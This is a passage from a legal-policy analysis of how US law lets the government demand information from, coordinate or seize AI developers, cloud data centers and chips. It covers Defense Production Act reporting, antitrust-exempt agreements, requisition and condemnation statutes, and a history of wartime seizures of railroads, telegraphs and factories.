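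| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's computing power | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no express single-site limit |
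| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

Sparsity is a technique that skips some multiplications by zero, and chip makers sometimes use it to advertise higher speeds. The proposed rule would have excluded the example cluster because its computing power is exactly 10^20, but one more chip would have brought it under the rule. Two linked data centers with 60,000 chips each might have counted as one cluster under the proposed rule, but not under the order.

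The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The bureau also said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The leading developers' models have surely passed it since, because a cluster like the one in the example can do so in a month.

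The rule relied on companies to describe their own activities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, urged the bureau in its comment on the proposal to create a registry of large groups of chips. It also wanted more direct verification over time, for example through security features on the chips that confirm their location and use.

Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The repeal ended the instruction to collect the reports, but Commerce still has the legal power to collect them under President Obama's 2012 order. As long as the Act remains in force, Commerce could send AI companies another mandatory survey without a new executive order.

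The Trump administration has mostly asked for cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials use classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyber operations to decide which ones qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, warns that the voluntary system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It describes no new federal duty to report training runs or clusters.

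Developers may still feel some pressure to join. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer might prefer a 30-day review to the risk of a similar demand after release.

### Whether section 705 allows safety oversight

A company could have objected that the Biden administration was using an industry survey power to regulate AI safety. Section 705 refers to an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" whose scope and purpose officials define in advance. This wording suggests a limited study, but the order called for reports indefinitely. The proposed rule would also have let the bureau ask for any "other information" about a model's safety and reliability.

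The administration's own explanation supported this argument. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a reasonable goal, but it sounds more like product safety than defense production.

Commerce had already answered this kind of objection in its Federal Register notice. It wrote that manufacturers already use AI in military vehicles, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software. An unpredictable model could cause a fatal accident, and the military cannot rely on a model that hackers can manipulate. The defense industry also has to prepare for enemies who might use AI to develop weapons. Commerce therefore wanted safety test results to help it judge which models the defense industry could use and what threats that industry would face. It wanted the reports to continue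 because policymakers needed up-to-date information about the industry.

Commerce's reply is strong on clusters, the security of model weights and the reliability of models, all of which affect what American industry can supply. It is weaker on whether a model could influence public events, and weakest on the open-ended demand for other information. Section 705 mentions "reports and the keeping of such records", so repeated reporting has some basis in the text. A court would probably have upheld most of the program, especially since the section gives the president so much discretion. No court seems to have decided the question before the repeal.

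Buchanan said that companies had to meet the bar of safety before release, but section 705 could not have enforced that requirement even if the program was lawful. The section lets officials find out that a model failed a test, but it gives them no power to stop the company from releasing it.

The voluntary reviews of 2026 could also make a later mandatory survey a little harder to defend. Developers that have already given their test results to one agency could argue that the government has adequate data and is not allowed to demand it again.

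### How companies can cooperate under section 708

Competitors who meet to discuss capacity, customers or production plans risk an antitrust case. Section 708 reduces that risk if they hold these discussions under a voluntary agreement. The president must first find that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The president, or an official with delegated authority, may then consult companies about an agreement.

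The procedure is quite demanding:

1. The official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, at least 10 days before approaching the companies. The attorney general must approve the approach.
2. The government announces each meeting to develop the agreement at least seven days ahead. Representatives of the attorney general and the commission attend, and someone keeps a full transcript. The official can close a meeting to the public if it will cover matters such as classified information.
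3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The attorney general finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

An agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. The government must actively supervise it and may change or end it at any time. A company that relies on the antitrust defense must prove that its actions fell within the agreement's scope and followed its terms. The defense does not protect companies that acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

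President Trump began this process for weapons on June 11, 2026. In a memorandum to the defense secretary, published in the Federal Register (2026), he found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might prevent the United States from producing enough munitions. He delegated to the secretary the power to arrange voluntary agreements. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply.

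Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said the purpose was for suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He had been pushing for the idea for nine months. The Pentagon was also trying to refill its stockpiles after operations against Iran.

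The memorandum did not create an agreement or order any company to join one. It concerns only munitions, so an agreement on AI would need a new presidential finding. Section 708 has no expiry date, so the Pentagon could keep working on the munitions agreements even if most of the Act lapses on December 11.

### An agreement among AI or cloud companies

Cloud companies could use a voluntary agreement to prepare a reserve of compute for a war or a major cyberattack. Suppose ten companies each promised 2,000 chips. The military would have 20,000 chips, enough to run existing models but too scattered to train a large new one. One company could instead supply all 20,000 from a single site while the other nine took over its displaced customers. To plan that, competitors would have to discuss spare capacity and divide up customers, which antitrust law makes risky.

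The displaced customers might still sue. Section 708 gives a company a defense to a breach of contract claim only if the company broke the contract mainly because of action taken during an emergency to carry out the agreement. The company must also limit the customer's losses as far as it can. In the example, the cloud company could probably use this defense if it moved the developer to another provider's chips during an attack. It could not use the defense for a peacetime exercise, so it would need the developer's consent or a suitable clause in the lease.

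AI developers could agree to share details of attempts to steal model weights, or to adopt the same security tests. More controversially, they could agree to delay training runs above a certain size until each company had better security. This could make sense if every developer wanted to slow down but feared that its rivals would not.

An agreement to delay AI development would be the hardest of these to approve, because the companies would be jointly limiting what they produce. The attorney general would have to find that nothing less restrictive would work, and the president would have to explain how the delay helped national defense. The agreement would not bind developers who stayed out, including those in China, and section 708 offers no protection from European competition law.

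The government cannot use section 708 to force a company to join an agreement, but the threats against Anthropic in February 2026 might make a developer doubt that it is free to refuse.

### A reserve of executives

Section 710(e) lets the president train a reserve of executives to fill senior government positions in a national defense emergency. The government has few people who know how to run a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the reserve could include engineers and managers from cloud companies. They could learn government procedures in advance and help officials divide computing time or keep a site working in an emergency.

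H.R. 7688 would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise" and have it work on supply chains and skills shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its members would also report on useful technologies to a new subcommittee that would consider AI and semiconductors, among other fields.

An executive on leave from one cloud company would have a conflict of interest if they helped decide how many chips its competitors had to give up, and they would see those competitors' confidential reports while doing so. The reserve also depends on volunteers, so a developer's engineers could refuse to join.

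### From reporting to allocation

Commerce must write a plan before an allocation, and cluster reports would provide much of the information it needs, including the owner, location and computing power of every large site. Reports from developers would add which training runs an allocation might interrupt and who holds the weights. With up-to-date reports, Commerce could probably draft a plan in days rather than first having to send out a survey and wait for answers.

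Commerce itself linked reporting to later action in 2024, when it wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that American companies' most capable models "are available to the defense industrial base". Its examples were mild, such as stimulating the development of certain models, but the same information would help officials who wanted to place rated orders or allocate computing time.

The confidentiality rule would not prevent the government from using reported information to allocate computing power, because it restricts disclosure and does not mention use. Section 705 covers the administration of "this Act", which includes allocation. A company might have a better objection if officials demanded information only to prepare a seizure under another law, but that objection would be of little use if the company had already reported its cluster for an ordinary survey.

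Cluster reports would still omit much of what a government would need to use the machines. The 2023 order did not require cluster owners to report their idle capacity, their lease commitments or which staff kept the site running. Officials could request these details in a further survey, but they would also need passwords, working software and the engineers' cooperation.

A developer could also cross the threshold between quarterly reports. If it planned nothing above the threshold on April 15, but changed its mind the next day and used the whole example cluster, it could pass 10^26 operations by May 15, and its next report would not be due until July 15.

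The government might try to use section 705 to obtain the model weights themselves. Weights are a form of information, and the section allows the president to obtain "such information" as is necessary or appropriate. A developer would reply that Congress wanted to let officials study an industry, not collect its most valuable product for free. The developer seems to have the better argument, because otherwise the government would have little reason to buy any software or design that it could subpoena. The 2023 order did not test this use of section 705, since it covered only who held the weights and how they protected them.

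## Laws that allow the government to take possession

In a requisition, the government takes the title, possession or use of private property, whether or not the owner agrees, and must pay for it.

If officials took only the use of the example cluster, the cloud company's staff might keep running the machines but work solely for the government. A rated order for all the capacity could look much the same to the staff, but the government would then be a customer whose rights end with the contract.

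### What the Act allowed until 1953

In the original law, U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, as well as the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. The president first had to determine that:

- national defense needed the use of the property;
- the need was immediate and allowed neither delay nor another source of supply;
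- the government had exhausted all other means of obtaining it on fair and reasonable terms.

The government could take property even in peacetime and even if the owner had not refused an order. The president set the compensation. An owner who thought it too low received 75% of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. If the president had valued the example cluster's chips at $3.5 billion and the cloud company had objected, the company would have received $2.625 billion while it sued. Once the government no longer needed the property, the former owner generally had a chance to buy it back at fair value.

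This wording would have covered a chip factory, a warehouse of chips and the example cluster. Since Title II ended in June 1953, the Act has contained no general power to seize property. The pending House bill would not restore one, judging by the Congressional Research Service's summary. The Act had lacked a requisition power for almost half a century when, as Schadlow recounts, Senator Phil Gramm called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" in 2001.

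*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), by a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, argues that the current text matters less than it seems because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law. That is true over a period of months. Congress passed the original Act, including Title II, about 11 weeks after North Korea invaded South Korea. But until Congress acts, officials have only existing laws, each of which covers much less than Title II did. None of the main ones expires with the Act on December 11.

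### Section 18 and a refused military order

The broadest surviving power over factories is in the 1948 draft law, now called the Military Selective Service Act. Its section 18, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section, does not require a war or a declared emergency. It works in three steps:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy programs.
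2. An agency orders them from a company whose plant, mine or other facility can produce them, and tells the company that the order comes under section 18.
3. If the company refuses or fails to give the order the required priority, or to deliver the right goods on time, the president may take immediate possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" it has and operate it to produce what the government needs.

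If a company and the government do not agree on a price, the company must still deliver the order and accept fair compensation later. The government also pays fair rent for any facility it takes. The section sets no time limit on possession, but the company keeps title to the facility, and state and federal employment laws still apply to the workers. Willfully refusing to fill the order or give it priority is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

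The main obstacle for AI chips is that, before placing an order worth more than $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. At $35,000 per chip, the government could order only 714 chips without notice. Long recesses do not count toward the 60 days, and a final adjournment breaks the count, so the wait for a notice sent in early December might have to start again in January. The section also lets either house veto the order. The Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so that part is probably void, but the notice and waiting requirements may still apply.

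The limit applies to each order, so officials might try to place many orders of $24 million each. But a judge would probably see 15 identical orders to one company in a week as evasion.

Section 18 is well suited to seizing a chip factory in the United States. If Intel refused a $300 million order for military processors after the 60 days had passed, the president could take over the factory and run it. The law is harder to use against Nvidia, because other companies make its chips. If Nvidia refused an order, the government could not take TSMC's factory in Arizona, since the facility must belong to the company that refused.

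Section 18 has a special rule for steel. The defense secretary can require all steel producers to reserve a percentage of their output for military orders and can take the plants of those that refuse. Congress has never added a similar rule for chips.

### Title 10 in war or when war is imminent

A second law, the *Industrial mobilization* section of the U.S. Code (Title 10, section 4882, formerly section 2538), applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It dates from a 1916 law, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The president, through the head of any department, may order necessary products from any company that usually makes them or could make them. If the company refuses to give the order priority, make the goods as ordered or sell them at a price the department head considers reasonable, the president may take immediate possession of its plant.

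The plant must be equipped to make arms, ammunition, their parts or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or the department head must believe it could readily be converted to make them. The owner receives a fair rental. A person who fails to comply faces up to three years in prison and a fine.

The Title 10 section gives the president more freedom than section 18 in some ways, since it has no $25 million limit and does not require notice to Congress. It doesn't define imminent war, so the president would presumably decide whether war is imminent and defend that decision in court later. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would give the government a plausible case for calling war imminent, and it would also cut off most of the world's advanced chips. The section sets no end date for possession, but it lets the government use the plant only for products needed in war or when war is imminent.

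Congress also left a few narrower wartime powers in place. One, in 50 U.S.C. 82, covers ships, aircraft and other war material, and the factories that produce them. Others cover merchant ships and transport systems. These powers might help the government move chips or take over a military contractor's factory, but Congress did not write them with computing in mind.

### Whether a data center is a plant

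Section 18 and Title 10 would apply to the example cluster only if a data center can count as a plant or facility that produces something. The government would first argue that training produces something, because it uses electricity and machine time to make a file of weights that the military can use much as it uses other equipment. Federal purchasing rules define "supplies" as all property except land, so a trained model might count as a necessary supply. Section 18 also covers any "other facility", a wider term than "plant".

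The companies would have the better argument. Title 10 repeatedly refers to manufacturing, and people do not ordinarily say that a data center manufactures anything. Section 18 covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, whereas the Defense Production Act now lists services separately. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law means physical things and excludes digital files. That case concerned a different statute, but a judge would probably find the reasoning persuasive. Computing time, which the cloud company sells, is even less like an article than a set of weights is.

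The lease would also make it harder for the government to take the data center. The government would order a model from the developer, because the cloud company does not make models. If the developer refused, section 18 would let the president take the developer's facilities, but the data center belongs to the cloud company. Title 10 covers a company "owning or operating" the plant, so officials could argue that the developer operates a cluster it has leased in full. The cloud company would reply that its own staff run the site. A developer that trained models in its own data center could not argue that the facility belonged to another company.

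The government could also rely on Section 18, which treats a facility as capable of producing an item if the facility is already "producing or furnishing" it, or if the president determines that the facility can readily be converted to do so. Officials could argue that a data center can furnish chips because staff can unplug and ship them. They would then order 10,000 of the data center's chips and threaten to take the site if the cloud company refused.

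I doubt a court would accept this, because the same reasoning would make every office with computers count as a computer factory. Even if a court did, the president could operate the seized site only "for the production of such articles or materials" as the government required. That wording would support removing chips better than it would support training a model on them.

### Communications facilities

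Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, titled *War powers of President* in the U.S. Code, lets the president close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or authorize a government department to use or control it. The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States and consider the action necessary for national security, but the facility's owner does not need to have refused an order. These powers end no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can set an earlier date by concurrent resolution.

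A separate part of section 706 covers radio and is much easier to invoke, since a "national emergency" or "public peril" is enough. It lets the president close or take control of radio stations and of devices that emit radio waves in a certain range. The devices must be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, so this part would not cover a cluster of AI chips, even though the chips leak some radio waves.

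The wire power matters more because a data center exchanges data with users through fiber-optic cables. The Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to a transmission. The government could argue that a chatbot receives messages and sends replies by cable, so the servers that generate the replies are part of a communications facility. If that argument succeeded, the president could shut down the whole cluster or have the chips removed.

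Reading the wire power to cover a computing cluster probably goes too far. In the example cluster, the cables mainly support the computing, and a training run needs almost no contact with the outside world. The Federal Communications Commission has distinguished data processing from communications since the 1970s. Congress added the wire power just after Pearl Harbor. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's report on the bill, concerned communications systems, which then meant mainly the telephone and telegraph networks.

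The government would have a much stronger case for taking over the cables and network equipment that connect the cluster to the internet. If it shut them down, the developer could no longer serve users from that site, but a training run inside the building could continue. A run spread across several data centers would stop or slow down.

Section 706 requires just compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, under the same 75% rule that Title II had, but it does not mention payment when the government only closes one. An owner whose facility is closed would have to rely on the Constitution for compensation. Individuals who willfully disobey can go to prison for a year, but the ordinary fine for a company is only $5,000.

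### Property with a foreign connection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 sanctions law, requires the president to first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section then lets the president block or regulate the use and transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The law applies to property and people under US jurisdiction.

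Blocking freezes property without transferring it to the government. If a company from the United Arab Emirates leased a tenth of the example cluster, the president could probably stop it from using those chips, but the cloud company would still own them. A cluster with only American owners, lenders and customers would be outside this power.

The law also allows the president to "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Officials might read this as permission to make the cloud company run the Emirati customer's chips for the Pentagon. But Congress added a separate confiscation power in 2001, which suggests the older wording did not let the government take property for itself.

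Under this section, the president can confiscate property only while the country is fighting an armed conflict, or after a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the president determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Title then passes to whatever agency or person the president chooses, permanently if the president wishes, and the section does not provide for compensation. President Bush used this power in 2003 to take Iraqi government funds.

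This would cover chips that a hostile government owned in an American data center. It would not cover TSMC's factory in Arizona during a war over Taiwan, since TSMC would not be the attacker. In wartime, the older Trading with the Enemy Act lets the president take over property of any foreign country or its nationals, including friendly ones.

### Condemnation of land and buildings

Eminent domain is the government's ordinary power to take property for public use. The government can use it without a war, an emergency or a refused order. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023) section, a federal officer authorized by law to acquire real estate for a public use may ask the attorney general to start a court case, called a condemnation. The attorney general must do so within 30 days.

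The government can take ownership quickly by filing a declaration of taking and depositing its own estimate of the compensation with the court. Title passes at that moment. The judge decides when the occupants must leave, and an appeal does not delay the transfer of title. If the government deposits $800 million for the example cluster's land and building, and the court later values them at $1 billion, the government owes another $200 million, plus interest on that amount.

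Officials can sometimes enter property before they file. In *United States v. Parcel of Land With Improvements Thereon* (1951), a federal trial court read an earlier ruling to mean that they need no special statute to do this if they have authority to acquire the property and Congress has provided money to pay for it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dow* (1958) that the taking in such a case dates from the day the government enters.

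The procedure covers only land and interests in land, which seriously limits its use for compute. A court would probably treat the building, its wiring and much of the cooling system as part of the land. Servers are more likely to count as movable property, because they slide out of their racks and owners replace them every few years. In that case, the cloud company could remove its chips if the judge gave it enough time.

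The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let officials condemn land together with "any personal property located thereon or used therewith", which would plainly have included servers. The current procedure lacks that wording. A military condemnation law in the U.S. Code lets the government use land immediately during war or when war is imminent, but the purposes it lists are things like fortifications, munitions plants and the power supply for those plants.

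### Four kinds of property

The table applies these laws to an American chip factory, a warehouse of finished chips, the example cluster and an American company's data center in Norway.

| Law | Chip factory | Warehouse of chips | Example cluster | Data center in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 | Yes, after a refused order | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Title 10 | Yes, after a refused order, in war or when war is imminent | No | Doubtful | No |
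| Section 706 | No | No | Probably only network links | No |
| Emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Orders to the American parent, if a foreign interest exists |
| Eminent domain | Land, building and perhaps fixed machinery | Building only | Building, probably not the chips | No |

The warehouse may be the most surprising case, because even chips in boxes can be legally hard to seize. If a distributor owns them, the government can get them with a rated order instead of a seizure. But suppose a cloud company has bought 20,000 chips, worth $700 million, for its next data center. It sells computing time and has never sold chips, so it can refuse a rated order for them under Commerce's ordinary rules. Title 10 does not apply because the warehouse does not manufacture anything, and condemnation would give the government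 the building but not the chips. Section 18 would help only if a court accepted the argument about "furnishing". Title II would have covered these chips as equipment, so its end left a gap in the government's power to take finished goods from an owner who does not want to sell.

Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, which weighs against applying these laws to the data center in Norway. Section 706 covers only facilities within US jurisdiction. Section 18 and Title 10 do not specify where a plant must be, but a companion provision of Title 10 directs the defense secretary to list only plants in the United States and its territories. In practice, American officials could not enter the site without Norway's consent.

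The US government does have power over the parent company. If a Norwegian subsidiary owned the data center, the president could use the emergency economic powers to bar the parent from sending it chips, software or technical help. That might eventually shut the site down, but it would not give the government any computing time.

### The building without the model

A lawful seizure of the example cluster would not make the government the owner of the model stored there. Section 18, Title 10 and section 706 concern plants, facilities, apparatus and equipment, and none of them mentions software, trade secrets or data. The developer would still own the weights after officials took over someone else's building. Condemnation gives the government even less, because it might not include the disks.

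The developer would also normally encrypt the weights, so officials would need the keys. Section 18 makes it a crime to refuse the original order, but it does not expressly require anyone to help the government run the site afterwards. An engineer at the developer who refused to give up a password would probably not violate it. Section 706 could be more useful because it penalizes willful failure to do anything the president lawfully requires under it, but the government would still have to show that the password concerned a communications facility.

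If officials obtained a readable copy, whether they could legally use it would be a separate question. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent or copyright owner generally cannot stop the federal government from using its work and can only sue for compensation. Nobody has settled whether copyright protects model weights, and the section does not cover trade secrets, which are probably the developer's strongest claim. The section also does not require the developer to hand over a copy.

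A government that wanted the model would therefore do better to start by approaching the developer than by seizing the building. It could buy a license or try to compel a contract under Title I.

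## Seizures of industry in wartime

American presidents have taken over private companies dozens of times, mostly during the two world wars and mostly to end or prevent strikes. Very few of these seizures followed a company's refusal to supply the government, though a seizure of AI compute would probably begin that way.

### The railroads

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railroad executives formed a voluntary board to coordinate traffic. But by the end of the year, loaded freight cars were jamming the yards near the Atlantic ports, and railroad workers were demanding higher pay. On December 5 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, told Congress that the lines needed to operate as a single system. President Wilson proclaimed federal control three weeks later, and it took effect on December 28.

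An Army spending law of August 1916 had already authorized the president to take possession of any transportation system in time of war. Wilson cited that law and the declarations of war, according to a table of seizures that U.S. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case.

The government took over the use of the railroads, while the owners kept title to them. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, became director general. In May 1918 he replaced the railroad presidents with federal managers, though he chose most of them from the railroads' own officers. He moved traffic between competing lines, raised wages and ordered standard locomotives for the whole network.

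Congress did not set the railroads' compensation until March 1918. Each railroad then received a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years ending in June 1917. These rents totaled roughly $900 million a year. The railroads earned less than this under federal control, and the government lost more than $1 billion.

Federal control of the railroads lasted 26 months, more than half of them after the fighting ended. Some people wanted it to continue, but Congress returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920.

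### The telephone and telegraph systems

In 1918 the telegraph company Western Union dismissed workers for joining a union. It then rejected a compromise from the National War Labor Board, even after President Wilson asked it to accept. The union called a strike for July 8 but postponed it while Congress debated a takeover. A joint resolution of July 16 authorized Wilson to take over the telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems. He took over the telegraph and telephone lines later that month, although the telephone companies had no part in Western Union's dispute.

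Postmaster General Albert Burleson took charge of the telephone lines, but the existing managers kept running them. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, negotiated an agreement that covered its interest payments and usual dividends. Burleson raised long-distance rates and charged new customers a connection fee. Despite federal control, telephone operators in New England went on strike in April 1919 and won a raise. Congress repealed the resolution authorizing federal control that July, and the companies got their lines back at the end of the month, after about a year.

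The War Department also took several factories and buildings during the war so that other companies could use them. In Hoboken, New Jersey, it took property from a tea company, a land company and a maker of motor parts, and let Remington use it to make cartridges. It took a carpet factory in Massachusetts for another cartridge manufacturer. The modern equivalent would be to take the example cluster from its developer and let a rival use it for military work. An enamelware maker and a safe maker lost their plants after they failed to fill compulsory orders.

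### North American Aviation

In 1941, six months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, was building about a fifth of the country's military aircraft. Wage talks with the United Automobile Workers broke down in late May, and the union struck on June 5. The White House warned on June 7 that the Army would take over the plant if the strikers did not return, and President Roosevelt ordered the seizure on June 9.

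*Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941) did not cite a statute that authorized the seizure. It relied on Roosevelt's May 27 proclamation of an unlimited national emergency, the company's government contracts, and the government's ownership of machinery, materials and unfinished aircraft in the plant. A 1940 law let him seize a plant whose owner refused to fill a military order, but this owner had not refused. If the government installed its own chips in the example cluster under Title III, it could try a similar argument from ownership, though the argument would be much weaker for the other chips in the building.

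The Army had prepared little for the seizure. *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the Army's official history of wartime labor, describes a War Department study of plant seizures that officials had not yet written up when the Army entered the plant. The operation still went well. The company's managers stayed, and production resumed within three days. The Army returned the plant on July 2, after the two sides agreed on a wage increase and on a "maintenance of membership" rule, which required union members to stay in the union.

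### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward sold clothes, tools and household goods by mail and in stores. It had 640 department stores and annual sales of about $600 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). Its chairman, Sewell Avery, had accepted an earlier order from Roosevelt under protest, according to the national security law publication Lawfare. In early 1944 he refused to extend a union contract in Chicago, despite an order from the National War Labor Board, which Roosevelt had set up in 1942.

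Roosevelt ordered a seizure on April 25. Soldiers entered the company's headquarters the next day, when 12,000 union members were on strike, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. The Army's history also describes a strike before the seizure, though Frankfurter's table does not list one. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out while he shouted "To hell with the government!", according to The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The Department of Commerce ran the Chicago facilities for two weeks, until the workers voted on whether to keep their union. The union won, but Avery still refused to renew its contract.

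After a strike in December, Roosevelt sent in the Army. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, he said workers in critical war plants might join the strike if the government did nothing. The War Department had tried hard to avoid the job because it did not want to run a mail-order business. At first it took only the properties in the dispute, but it found it could not run them without several others.

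Montgomery Ward's managers refused to cooperate, so the Army had to take control of the company's records and dismiss store managers and senior supervisors. It then delayed most of the changes the union wanted because it feared they would harm the government's court case. The Army kept the properties for almost ten months, until October 18, 1945, two months after Japan surrendered. By then it had carried out most of the union's demands.

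The company argued that a law allowing the seizure of plants "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of goods did not cover a retailer. A trial judge ruled for the company in January 1945, but an appeals court reversed in June, reading "production" broadly enough to include distributing goods. A government that wanted to treat a data center as a plant could cite the appeals court's decision, but it has little authority because the Supreme Court later dismissed the case as moot.

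### Causes of the 59 seizures

Frankfurter's table lists 59 seizures from June 1941 to Japan's surrender in August 1945. A whole industry, such as coal mining, counts as one seizure if a single order covered it.

| Main cause | Seizures |
|---|---|
| Labor dispute with a work stoppage | 41 |
| Labor dispute with no stoppage listed | 10 |
| Poor management, or late or faulty work | 6 |
| Suspected bribery of government buyers | 1 |
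| Refusal to sell at the government's price | 1 |

The table is missing a three-day seizure of a small Ohio railway in 1942, which the Army's history mentions but Frankfurter left out. The government made nine more seizures between the surrender and the end of 1946, all involving labor disputes. The seized property included plants with about half the country's oil-refining capacity.

Some of the strikes had little to do with pay. In Philadelphia in August 1944, white transit workers walked out because the company was training Black employees to drive streetcars. The Army took over the system two days later, and Black drivers were at work by August 17.

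The best precedent for an AI company's refusal to serve the military is probably Lord Manufacturing, a Pennsylvania company that would not deliver goods at prices set by the Navy. Roosevelt ordered its seizure in October 1944 under a law that Congress had passed that February to deal with such refusals. The Navy's appointees ran the company until the end of the war. Lord's dispute was about price, however, and none of the 59 seizures in the table began because a company limited how the military could use its product, as Anthropic did in 2026.

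Congress often acted only after the president had. Of the 12 seizures before June 25, 1943, 11 cited no specific statute. On that date Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act expressly let the president seize plants shut by strikes and made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant. Of the 47 seizures after that, 45 cited a statute. In the First World War, by contrast, Congress had authorized the railroad and telegraph takeovers in advance.

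The government also began to use seizures to punish defiance of the War Labor Board, which could not legally enforce its own orders. The Army had taken North American Aviation because it needed aircraft, but in November 1943 it took 13 tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. A War Department labor official wrote that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". This seems relevant to the voluntary reviews of AI models that began in 2026, because a government without an ordinary penalty may be tempted to use an emergency power instead. It would still need a law that covered the case, and the 1943 act has expired.

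### Who ran the seized companies

Existing managers usually stayed if the dispute was with a union. In some orders, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let managers keep running the plants "to the maximum degree possible". In most of the Army's seizures, the company cooperated and acted as the Army's agent. The Army had to stop some managers from using the Army's authority to punish strikers.

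In all eight seizures that did not involve a labor dispute, the government replaced the managers or put its own people over them. It installed new boards at Brewster Aeronautical and Triumph Explosives, and a rival shipbuilder took over a shipyard in Los Angeles.

New managers did not always do better. Air Associates, an aircraft parts company in New Jersey, defied federal labor rulings in 1941 until its workers' strikes turned violent. The Army took it over on October 31, and the board replaced the managers under pressure from the War Department. Production returned to normal and the Army left after nearly nine weeks. But the company fell behind again within three months and improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942.

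S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells, refused to obey a War Labor Board order in August 1942, and the Army seized its plant. The owners would not help run it, so the Army hired a Texas manufacturer of cotton machinery to do so. The Army later found enough shells elsewhere at lower cost, but kept buying from the plant, partly to keep a woodworking machinery factory on the same site open. The Army held the property for three years.

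The government held seized businesses for periods ranging from two days, for an Ohio electric company, to more than four years, for an Oklahoma dam authority. Fourteen seizures ended between August 16 and 31, 1945, just after Japan surrendered, which suggests that many of the disputes were still unresolved.

Owners did not usually receive a large payment like the railroads' rent. The Army sometimes ran a plant with public money, but in other cases it used the company's own money, so the business earned and spent much as before. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 to a mining company for extra labor costs during more than five months of federal control.

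### Warnings before a seizure

Each of these six seizures came after at least three visible steps. The last two columns show how long after the first and the last of those steps the government took control.

| Seizure | Steps beforehand | From the first | From the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Voluntary board; regulator's report; proclamation | 8 months | 2 days |
| Telegraph and telephone, 1918 | Wilson's appeal; strike call; joint resolution | Under 2 months | About 2 weeks at most |
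| North American Aviation, 1941 | Talks fail; emergency proclamation; strike; White House warning | About 2 weeks | 2 days |
| S. A. Woods, 1942 | Case goes to labor board; board's order; case goes to president | 3 months | 1 day |
| Salem tanneries, 1943 | Case goes to labor board; order to return to work; case goes to president; Roosevelt's appeal | 10 weeks | Under a week |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | Earlier seizure; strike; case goes to president | 8 months | 8 days |

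The early steps usually gave months of notice, but the final step gave very little. In the Second World War, the clearest signal of a coming seizure was the labor board's referral of a case to the president, because the board had no other options left. The government took control one day after the referral at S. A. Woods, seven days after it in Salem and eight days after it at Montgomery Ward.

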